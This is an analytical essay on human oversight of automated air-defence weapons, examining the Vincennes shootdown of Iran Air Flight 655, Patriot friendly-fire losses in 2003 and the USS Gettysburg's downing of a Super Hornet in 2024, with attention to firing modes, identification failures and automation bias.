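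A change in the airliner's track number might have contributed. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted the Sides's number, 4131. A British warship was meanwhile using 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away, and at 06:52 one operator on the Vincennes called up the jet's data for five seconds. The jet's speed was 448 knots. Two of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, though its recorded speed before the launch never exceeded 385. The similarity may be a coincidence. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up inside the data link, because the two aircraft never had the same number at the same time, but a person still using the old number could have looked up the wrong aircraft.

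The first official account repeated the crew's mistakes. Crowe told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### What the approval was worth

The launch took a long series of deliberate human actions. An operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times, but the requests failed because the air-defence coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons, and the console kept displaying "SELECT WEAPON". The coordinator found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key, and an operator then had to press "FIRING AUTHORIZE" as well. These steps slowed the launch, but none required anyone to check whether the target was an F-14.

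Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigation had cleared Aegis and blamed its operators. Aegis's data was accurate, but its design deserves some of the blame because it made that data harder to use correctly. The large screens could not show altitude, so the captain had to ask for it or look at another display, and the IFF unit could assign a parked aircraft's code to one in the air.

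Crowe argued in an endorsement of the report that the crew's mistakes probably did not change the outcome. He reasoned that an attacker might also use a civilian code, fly in an air corridor and keep its radar off, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, even if it was climbing. The unidentified aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer warnings, so Crowe thought Rogers was entitled to connect it with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". Crist disagreed about the false altitude and thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

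If Crowe was right, and no reading available on the ship could have cleared the aircraft, the case for human approval is even weaker. Rogers would have approved the launch whatever the consoles showed, so the default, in practice, would have been to fire. Only the airliner's pilots could have prevented the launch, by answering the warnings or turning away.

The pilots probably did not know they had this choice. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military frequency. The other four went out on the civilian distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not monitoring, because they were busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres. The warnings gave a course and speed but did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The Vincennes could not quickly ask air traffic control, because US ships in the Gulf had only one suitable radio, which was tuned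 to the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take more than an hour.

### USS Stark and the cost of waiting

Rogers had good reason to fear waiting too long. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet mistakenly fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but did not shoot at it or the missiles, and had left the ship's automatic close-in gun on standby.

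After the attack on the Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement. According to Crowe, the new rules stressed that commanders did not have to wait for someone to shoot and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. Fogarty lists the Stark attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision. The Vincennes also had intelligence warnings of an attack around the Fourth of July, and Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

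When a weapon waits for human approval, a crew may fail to fire at an attacker, as on the Stark, or fire at a harmless aircraft, as on the Vincennes. Automatic fire might have protected the Stark, but only if its rules could have distinguished the Iraqi jet from the many aircraft that flew past US ships without attacking. The US Army used an automatic mode on its Patriot missiles in 2003, and that also led to fatal mistakes. Human approval failed again in 2024, when another Aegis cruiser shot down a US Navy jet.

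### Did the captain act reasonably?

Fogarty, Crist and Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information available at the time. Fogarty found no negligence by anyone in the Navy, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had started the gunboat fight and let an airliner fly into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody would face discipline. Crist had imposed an administrative censure, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn in a memorandum attached to Fogarty's report.

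The best-known criticism came from David Carlson, who commanded the Sides that day. He wrote in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's journal, in 1989 that the Vincennes had behaved aggressively for weeks and that other crews had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser". He saw the shootdown as the climax of that aggressiveness.

This criticism covers earlier events than the official finding, which mostly concerns the last four minutes. By then Rogers had a jammed gun, a ship heeling over at 30 knots and an aircraft that was not responding. But the gun battle resulted from a decision to close with the boats, and without the battle Rogers could have watched the aircraft. Rogers told the investigators that the ship had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards it, and headquarters had checked that the boats were not leaving before it approved the attack. This makes the decision defensible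 under the rules, but it does not show that the fight was necessary.

What happened aboard the Sides also weakens the argument that anyone would have made the same decision. Some of its operators thought the aircraft was a commercial flight, and Carlson judged it no threat because of its path, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His judgement was easier because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides. Carlson's operators said they had told their own tactical officer it was a commercial flight, but the officer did not remember hearing this, and the information never reached Rogers.

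### Better displays and training

Carlucci and Crowe promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF unit follow the selected track. The Navy also started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) traces the programme to both the Vincennes and Stark incidents.

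In early tests described in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), experienced officers in simulated coastal missions repeated many of the mistakes made on the Vincennes. They mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. In 87% of the exchanges in which they assessed a situation, they matched events to a pattern they already knew, and in only 12% did they work out a new explanation.

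The researchers designed displays around these habits and chose not to automate the decision itself. An arrow next to each track shows whether it is climbing, level or descending. A side view plots the track's past altitude and distance, along with the ranges of its weapons and the ship's weapons. Another panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions needed to believe it.

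Eight expert teams then each worked through four scenarios, two with the new displays and two without. The displays helped them identify significantly more of the important tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not near the end, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. With the displays, the teams also spent less time asking each other for basic data. They were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, but no more or less likely to warn aircraft or point fire-control radars at them.

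These results are encouraging for a ship in the Stark's position. They are less relevant to the Vincennes, because none of them measures how often a team would have fired at a harmless aircraft. The officers rated the panel of evidence highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but that was only their opinion. The effects of the individual displays also could not be separated, so nobody knows how much the altitude arrow contributed.

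Training was the other half of the programme. Johnston, Paris and Smith write in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that training and displays had each improved performance under stress. They planned a final comparison between eight six-person teams that had both and eight that had neither. Four teams had taken part by June 1999. The trained teams would get two and a half hours of computer lessons on making decisions, half an hour on teamwork, and two and a half hours of practice in which they replayed each scenario and identified their own mistakes.

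In one practice problem, an aircraft is still in its own country's airspace. The rules in the exercise forbid warning it until it leaves, but in waters as narrow as the Persian Gulf, it may already be close enough to fire by then. Less experienced students often handled this badly. A crew can't stop to discuss the problem when an aircraft is 12 miles away, but the replay let a team pause at that point and agree on what to do next time.

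## Patriot missiles and the friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard the two jets. A US Air Force F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery and destroyed its radar. Like Aegis, Patriot can either wait for a person's approval or fire unless someone stops it. An operator probably approved the shot at the Tornado, as the captain of the Vincennes did with Flight 655. The missiles that hit the F/A-18 launched automatically.

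### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where a small crew watches the tracks on a screen. The computer classifies each track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017) describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it (a restricted-time veto). *Army of None* adds that crews can set the mode separately for each type of threat and can still abort a missile in flight in either mode.

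John Hawley is a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. An engineer at the main contractor once told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Once Safeguard's operators gave the go-ahead, the computer ran most of the battle by itself. Hawley thinks this was a reasonable choice for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, fought at the edge of space.

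Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace as enemy missiles and the computer is much more likely to mistake one for the other. Hawley calls the computer's rules "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement while the computer ran the rest.

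When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to manage step by step. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army came out of the war with great confidence in automatic fire. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on it and tried without success to persuade the Army's system and training developers to be careful.

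### The Tornado

Patriot's job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot had no general air-defence role, but that crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, the aircraft was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent to an air base in Kuwait when the missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path and partly by the lack of an IFF reply. Its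 criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A working IFF would have prevented the mistake. Coalition aircraft used both encrypted and unencrypted codes. The board concluded that the Tornado did not answer the encrypted query because its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use the unencrypted codes because nobody had loaded them. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that this left the battery with a single means of identification.

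The crew also had very little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. *Army of None* describes a 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh out of training, in charge of two enlisted soldiers in the van. The others were guarding the perimeter because an American sergeant had thrown a grenade into a tent at a nearby base that night. The lieutenant radioed the other Patriot units to ask whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might have been in the wrong place, and the crew fired.

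### One minute or ten seconds?

Accounts of the Tornado case differ on how long the crew had and what would have happened if they did nothing. The Ministry of Defence says they had "about one minute" to decide whether to engage. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that operators had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution. Cummings cites a 2003 report by the Army command responsible for air and missile defence, and does not separate the Tornado case from the F/A-18 case.

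A ten-second veto implies that the battery was in automatic mode. Hawley's later account also suggests this, since it says that after the Tornado was lost, commanders looked for a way to let batteries "remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing. But *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) says the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and the operator authorised the shot. FlightGlobal reported that the system was "operating in autonomous mode", which sounds like automatic fire, but in the Ministry of Defence's report "autonomous" means that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters.

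The British board is the best source on this incident, since it had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from both British and American witnesses. In its summary, the board did not specify the firing mode, but it wrote that the crew launched the missile and that if they had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This makes most sense if the battery needed the crew's command to fire. The lieutenant's radio call also fits more easily into a minute than into ten seconds. The battery was therefore more likely in semi-automatic mode, with about a minute for the crew to decide, although the ten-second figure may be correct for a later step, such as the time between the computer's recommendation and the last chance to act on it.

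The disagreement matters because the two accounts imply different results if the Patriot crew had hesitated. If the battery fired unless they vetoed within ten seconds, the Tornado's crew would have died anyway. If it needed their approval, hesitating would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, and the Patriot crew fired early because the Army had taught them to. The British board found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

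The crew in the van believed that a missile was heading for their radar, so waiting would have been risky. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The Tornado's crew could also have prevented the shootdown if they had known that their IFF was not working, because there were procedures for returning without it. The ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

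### The F-16

The day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 flying south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar but hurt nobody.

In this case the F-16 pilot made the final decision to fire. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the battery's firing mode, its computer's classification of the F-16 or the time the pilot had to decide, so the incident is weak evidence about Patriot's automation. It does show that a false identification can be dangerous before anyone launches a Patriot missile, because a pilot who sees a radar lock has a strong reason to shoot first.

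### The order that fired on the F/A-18

*Army of None* describes two safeguards the Army added after these incidents. Batteries had to use the semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles and keep their launchers on standby, which let them track targets but not fire. According to Hawley, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch.

To fire at a supposed anti-radiation missile, a crew now had to bring the launchers to ready and then authorise the shot. For ballistic missiles, the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so the crew only had to bring the launchers to ready. As soon as they were ready, the computer would fire at any track it had classified as an attacking ballistic missile.

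On 2 April, Patriot units were strung out along the road to Baghdad rather than spread over an area as usual. Their radars may have interfered with one another, and the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries told a command centre they had detected an incoming missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

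Hawley says that the tactical director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The first available launcher fired two PAC-3s, a newer type of missile that switches on its own radar seeker near the target and destroys the target by hitting it. The seekers found no ballistic missile where the ground radar had directed them, but they detected an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. White saw the missiles coming, reported them over the radio and tried to dodge, but both hit his aircraft.

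White's IFF was working and his jet appeared on Patriot's radar as an aircraft, but this didn't protect him because the battery was not aiming at his jet. The Defense Science Board had given a simpler account, that Patriot classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The later account explains more of the evidence, though Scharre notes that Army investigators never established for certain why the missiles hit White's aircraft.

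It is also unclear whether the command post meant to fire. According to the Central Command summary quoted by NBC News, the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they did. In that case the second look took place, but the staff mistook the false track for a real missile, as the computer had. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. The tactical director gave an order to get ready, and the battery fired because of its settings.

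According to Hawley, the standby rule had unintentionally created a kind of approval step. The missiles could not launch until a person brought the launchers to ready, but this was also the normal way to prepare for a launch. A commander who readied the launchers to save time therefore also gave up the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the crew could have readied the launchers and still decided separately whether to fire, though responding to a real missile would have taken a few seconds longer.

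After the launch, the only veto left was to abort the missiles in flight. An Army board of inquiry thought there was enough evidence by then to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts they knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft. To abort, someone would have had to realise during the missiles' flight that the target was false, even though two batteries had just reported it. *Army of None* says that investigators found nobody at fault in either shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the proposed reprimand. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the findings took more than 20 months to come out.

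### How a tiny error rate kills

Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, and none of the missiles did any damage. But US batteries carried out 11 engagements in all, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

Even an extremely good classifier could have produced an 18% error rate, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the Board puts at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the region, the Board estimated that possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered "in the millions".

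Suppose there were two million such observations, each with the same small chance of ending in a mistaken engagement:

expected mistakes = 2,000,000 × chance of a mistake per observation

The last column of the table adds the nine real missiles.

| Chance of a mistake per observation | Expected mistakes | Mistakes as a share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 69% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 18% |
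| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 2% |

The middle row matches what happened. A system that treats friendly aircraft correctly 99.9999% of the time would still have an 86% chance (1 − e⁻²) of making at least one mistake in such a war. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements. The classifier is equally good in both wars, but mistakes made up a larger share of engagements in the real one because almost everything in the sky was friendly.

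The ratio was worst for anti-radiation missiles. Of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, nine were against real ballistic missiles and one was against a target misidentified as a ballistic missile. The other was against the Tornado, the only target that Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are spread more evenly than they are. A Tornado whose IFF had failed, descending towards a battery, was in far more danger than an average aircraft. The false ballistic missile track probably came from interference between radars, which depends more on where the units are than on how many aircraft fly past. Looking for dangerous situations may therefore be more useful than trying to improve the average. The Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, and the British inquiry noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had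 considered where the Patriot batteries were.

The same arithmetic shows how much an operator needs outside information. With nine real missiles and two false ones, an operator who sees a missile on the screen should start out 82% sure that it is real. Suppose a well-placed neighbouring radar would report 90% of real missiles and 10% of false ones. If it reports nothing, the chance that the missile is real falls to 33%. If the neighbour is badly placed and would report only 10% of real missiles and no false ones, its silence lowers the chance only to 80%. These detection rates are invented, but the second case resembles that of the lieutenant, who was right to ask the other units but gained almost no information from their answer.

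Even a 33% chance that a target is a real missile may justify firing. Commanders in 2003 worried about chemical warheads, and a crew that held fire at a missile carrying one could lose far more than three lives. Better information would therefore not have prevented every mistaken shot, but it would have given the crew a basis for deciding.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success" and blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three shortfalls. The first was that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already revealed this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had made enough effort to fix it.

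The second was that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft each had their own picture of the sky and did not share it. No communication links or software existed for these air-defence systems to exchange and match their tracks, though people tended to assume they did so routinely. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", connected at best to its own battalion.

The third was how the Army operated Patriot. The procedures were largely automatic, and operators learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to 30 days in which friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Board asked for operators to be more involved and have more control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support this.

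These recommendations depend on one another. An operator who has more authority but the same screen will still see a Tornado displayed as an anti-radiation missile. If the Army had fixed only the third shortfall, the Tornado's crew would probably still have died, because a human already seems to have made a decision in their case. Fixing either of the first two would have made that decision more likely to be right.

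### Trust, training and vigilance

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert at the right moment. He described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that alertness was only part of the problem, and that the Army had been creating the conditions for these accidents for years.

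Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify its targets. The developers never fully fixed the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army's inquiry described a culture of "trusting the system without question". Trusting it usually worked. The battery that shot down the Tornado also made four of the nine successful interceptions, and its crew would have had little reason from experience to doubt the screen. Laboratory experiments have found the same automation bias in many other settings.

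The Army made the problem worse after the 1991 war by cutting the training and experience of its Patriot crews and often putting inexperienced people in key positions. It taught crews to run air battles much as it taught them to set up the equipment, by repeating routines. The inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley argues that automation had made the job harder to learn. An operator who steps in only when something goes wrong has to understand how the computer produces its results, and gets little practice at overruling it.

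Better training cannot entirely solve the vigilance problem, because operators still spend hours watching a quiet screen. Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he admits he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work.

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". US rules require "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody has clearly defined the term, and Hawley says that officials have treated it as requiring little more than someone's presence at the controls. If operators approve whatever the computer recommends, the system fires the same shots in semi-automatic mode as in automatic mode, only a few seconds later.

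The claim goes a little too far for the Tornado. The lieutenant questioned the computer's answer and looked for evidence against it, but the battery's links were poor, and even a better-trained officer might have found no more. Training could have helped by teaching the lieutenant that a descending friendly aircraft can look like an anti-radiation missile, and that a few more seconds might change the classification. Hawley's description better fits the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, who did not know what the order would make the machine do and so had no control over it.

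Hawley's diagnosis deserves weight because he made it in advance. One of the Army's lead investigators told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Hawley is more modest. He says his field is good at predicting what kinds of errors will occur but weak at predicting when or how often.

### The case for keeping automatic fire

Hawley wants the Army to keep the automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on handling each one will not keep up, so too little trust in the computer is then as dangerous as too much. Suppose 12 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each. In semi-automatic mode, nine get through without anyone firing at them. In automatic mode, the battery engages all 12, and the operator has time to judge three of them.

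After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, went to the other extreme and took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Units then needed its specific permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for it. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. The Air Force still held this authority when he wrote in 2017.

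Whether a battery should wait for human approval before firing depends on the attack. When there is one supposed missile and many friendly aircraft are nearby, a false alarm is fairly likely and a crew can handle the single decision, so the battery should wait if the missile's flight time allows. When dozens of missiles arrive together, few of them are likely to be false alarms and nobody can approve every shot. Commanders have to recognise which situation they are in and remember which mode they have chosen, and the F/A-18 case shows how easily that can go wrong.

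Scharre makes a different argument for keeping people involved. Humans failed to stop either shootdown, but they noticed what had happened and changed how every battery operated. The conditions that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew could easily have recurred, and a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. People exercise this kind of control over hours and days, so it does not depend on anyone acting within ten seconds. However, it does not prevent the first mistake, and in 2003 the hasty correction helped cause the next one.

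### What changed afterwards

The Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch, put situations like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. It also tried out a new battalion-level command post, modelled on an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre, that would take over the firing decision from the two people in the van.

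A major software update was meant to correct many of the faults that appeared in the war. Hawley's team watched soldiers train for the update's operational test in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events but did not reach the required standard. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the Army's training standard could provide. Hawley complains that the request to release the software to units mostly ignored these problems.

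Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. A year later Hawley, who knew the test results at first hand, disagreed. Training courses were not much longer than before, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they had become highly skilled at operating Patriot. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not practised.

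## USS Gettysburg and the friendly jets of 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US F/A-18F Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed its target just after the two crew members ejected, the other narrowly missed, and everyone survived.

The Gettysburg carries Aegis, as the Vincennes did, and in both cases the captain decided to fire. People elsewhere in the Gettysburg's force knew that the jets were friendly. A watch officer on the admiral's staff had the authority to stop the cruiser but gave no order for almost five minutes.

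### The last jets home

The Gettysburg ran air and missile defence for the Truman's strike group, made up of the carrier and the ships that protect it. The group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to defend shipping against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. On the evening of 21 December it launched its first strikes on Houthi positions, and the Houthis fired back sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. A US official told TWZ that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

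The Navy released its investigation report in December 2025 with much of the text redacted. Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* reconstructs the evening from that report. Times are in UTC, three hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions. |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off. |
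| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons. A radar plane tracks eight more incoming threats, and commanders send some of the returning jets to help intercept them. |
| 21:09 | Two ships each fire at an incoming missile. |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks. |
| 23:24 | The Gettysburg fires at the first track, and about 40 seconds later at the second. |

Air Force Times puts the launches slightly later, at 23:25 to 23:26.

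The first track was a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other aircraft. It was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second, about five miles behind, had just taken fuel from it. The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

### Who decided, and how long they had

Three people aboard the cruiser took part in the decision, according to Shukla: the anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical action officer and the captain. The crew radioed that they were "engaging" the first track "with birds" (missiles) and fired in what they believed was self-defence. They then went through a similar process for the second track.

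No published account gives the Aegis firing mode. But the investigators judged the launches as the captain's decision, which would make little sense if Aegis had fired on its own under a preloaded rule. Aegis therefore very probably needed human approval to fire, an arrangement called management by consent.

The crew probably had one or two minutes, and at most three, between detecting the tracks and firing at the first. They would have had longer if they had followed the jets continuously. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches because a helicopter was landing on it.

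Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the effect in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote in early 2025, before the Navy released its report, and relied on unnamed sources. In his account, at least one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet that the cruiser later shot down. The ship then shut off part of its radar for the helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, an operator labelled it a "Vampire", the term for an incoming hostile missile.

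Eyer also writes that the group was under an air-attack warning, under which ships were to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". This made shooting the default for an unidentified track, though a person still had to approve the shot. Every fault in the identification equipment therefore made the jets more likely to be shot at.

### Five sources of information, all degraded

There were many such faults.

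| Source | What it should have provided | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF | A friendly reply from each jet | It failed about 11 times a day in the week before, and five times in the last five hours |
| Link 16 | Each aircraft's own report of its identity and position | It was down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00, and had been unreliable for weeks |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability | A picture combining the radars of several ships and aircraft | It had known faults, and Eyer says it was not working that night |
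| The cruiser's main radar | An unbroken track of each jet | The crew had reduced its coverage for the helicopter |
| The radar plane overhead | An independent view from above | Its radar had problems |

The crew had not reported the last five IFF failures, although the group's standing orders required every ship to have working IFF. A new watch then took over in the combat information centre while jets were returning to the carrier. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. An operator who thinks IFF works will take a missing reply as evidence of an enemy, even though the fault could explain it.

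Eyer explains that Aegis also has an automatic safeguard, which sends an IFF query before any missile launch and blocks the shot if a friendly reply comes back. This is in effect an automated veto over the crew, but the shot goes ahead if no reply arrives. The safeguard would have protected the jets only if their replies had got through.

According to Eyer, faulty software in the cruiser's command system was holding up IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and reports from the electronic-warfare operators, who recognise aircraft by their radar signals. One of these operators had identified the jet correctly but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck.

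Three checks that share the same software give much less protection than they seem to. In an invented example where each check misses a friendly aircraft 10% of the time, all three would miss the same aircraft once in 1,000 times if they failed independently, but once in ten if a shared software fault made them fail together. A crew will still naturally feel surer after seeing no sign of a friend on three displays than on one.

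On the Vincennes, Aegis had the correct altitude, but the crew ignored it. The Gettysburg's error was closer to the usual automation bias. Investigators found that its crew relied too much on information from their equipment, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The investigators thought that "multiple data points" should still have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly.

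### The missile in flight as a second veto window

A crew can sometimes stop a missile after launching it. In US air-defence procedure, "cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" means stopping those too, if technically possible. The Gettysburg fired SM-2s. Most versions of the SM-2 rely on the ship's radar for guidance, as the Vincennes's missiles did, so the ship can still influence them late in the flight.

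This second window is attractive because a crew can fire in time to meet a real threat and keep checking the target while the missile flies. But someone has to do that checking after the launch, when the crew's attention is likely to move to the next target. Aborting is also risky, because if the target is a real cruise missile, the ship may not have time to fire again.

The Gettysburg incident contained several chances to stop a missile.

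| Chance to intervene | Approximate length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to the first launch | One to two minutes | The captain approved the shot |
| First missile in flight | Less than 40 seconds | It destroyed the jet |
| From the first launch to the second | 40 seconds | The captain approved another shot |
| Second missile in flight | Not published | It missed |

The second row is based on what the trailing jet's crew saw. They saw the first missile explode and then the second leave the ship, so the first must have flown for less than the 40 seconds between launches.

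The crew of the first jet were watching the cruiser, but they could not have used most of that time because they assumed the missile was going after a drone. They realised they were the target only when it reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. "Are you seeing this?" the pilot asked the weapons officer, and soon afterwards they ejected. They could not have reached the cruiser's operators, explained the mistake and had the missile stopped in the few seconds left. An abort was realistic only if someone who already knew the jet was friendly spoke up at the moment of launch.

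The crew of the second jet called Mayday and used their afterburners to try to outrun the missile. They saw its motor burn out about five seconds before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, a distance of about 100 feet according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Washington Times wrote that this missile "deactivated before impact", which could mean that somebody aborted it. But the crew reported seeing it explode when it hit the water, which makes an abort less likely. Their burst of speed, or luck, better explains the miss.

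### Five minutes without an order

The strike group used "command by negation", the arrangement that General Crist had described in the case of the Vincennes. The captain of the Gettysburg could fire without asking the admiral, but the admiral could overrule the captain, as could the battle watch captain, who followed the fighting on the admiral's behalf. A launch therefore needed the cruiser captain's approval (management by consent) but went ahead unless the admiral vetoed it (management by exception).

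At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on what the cruiser had called an anti-ship missile. Then someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Word of possible friendly fire (Navy code word "Bittersweet") spread among the staff, but investigators found that the battle watch captain did not order the cruiser to break off, hold fire or cease fire "for almost five minutes", according to Air Force Times.

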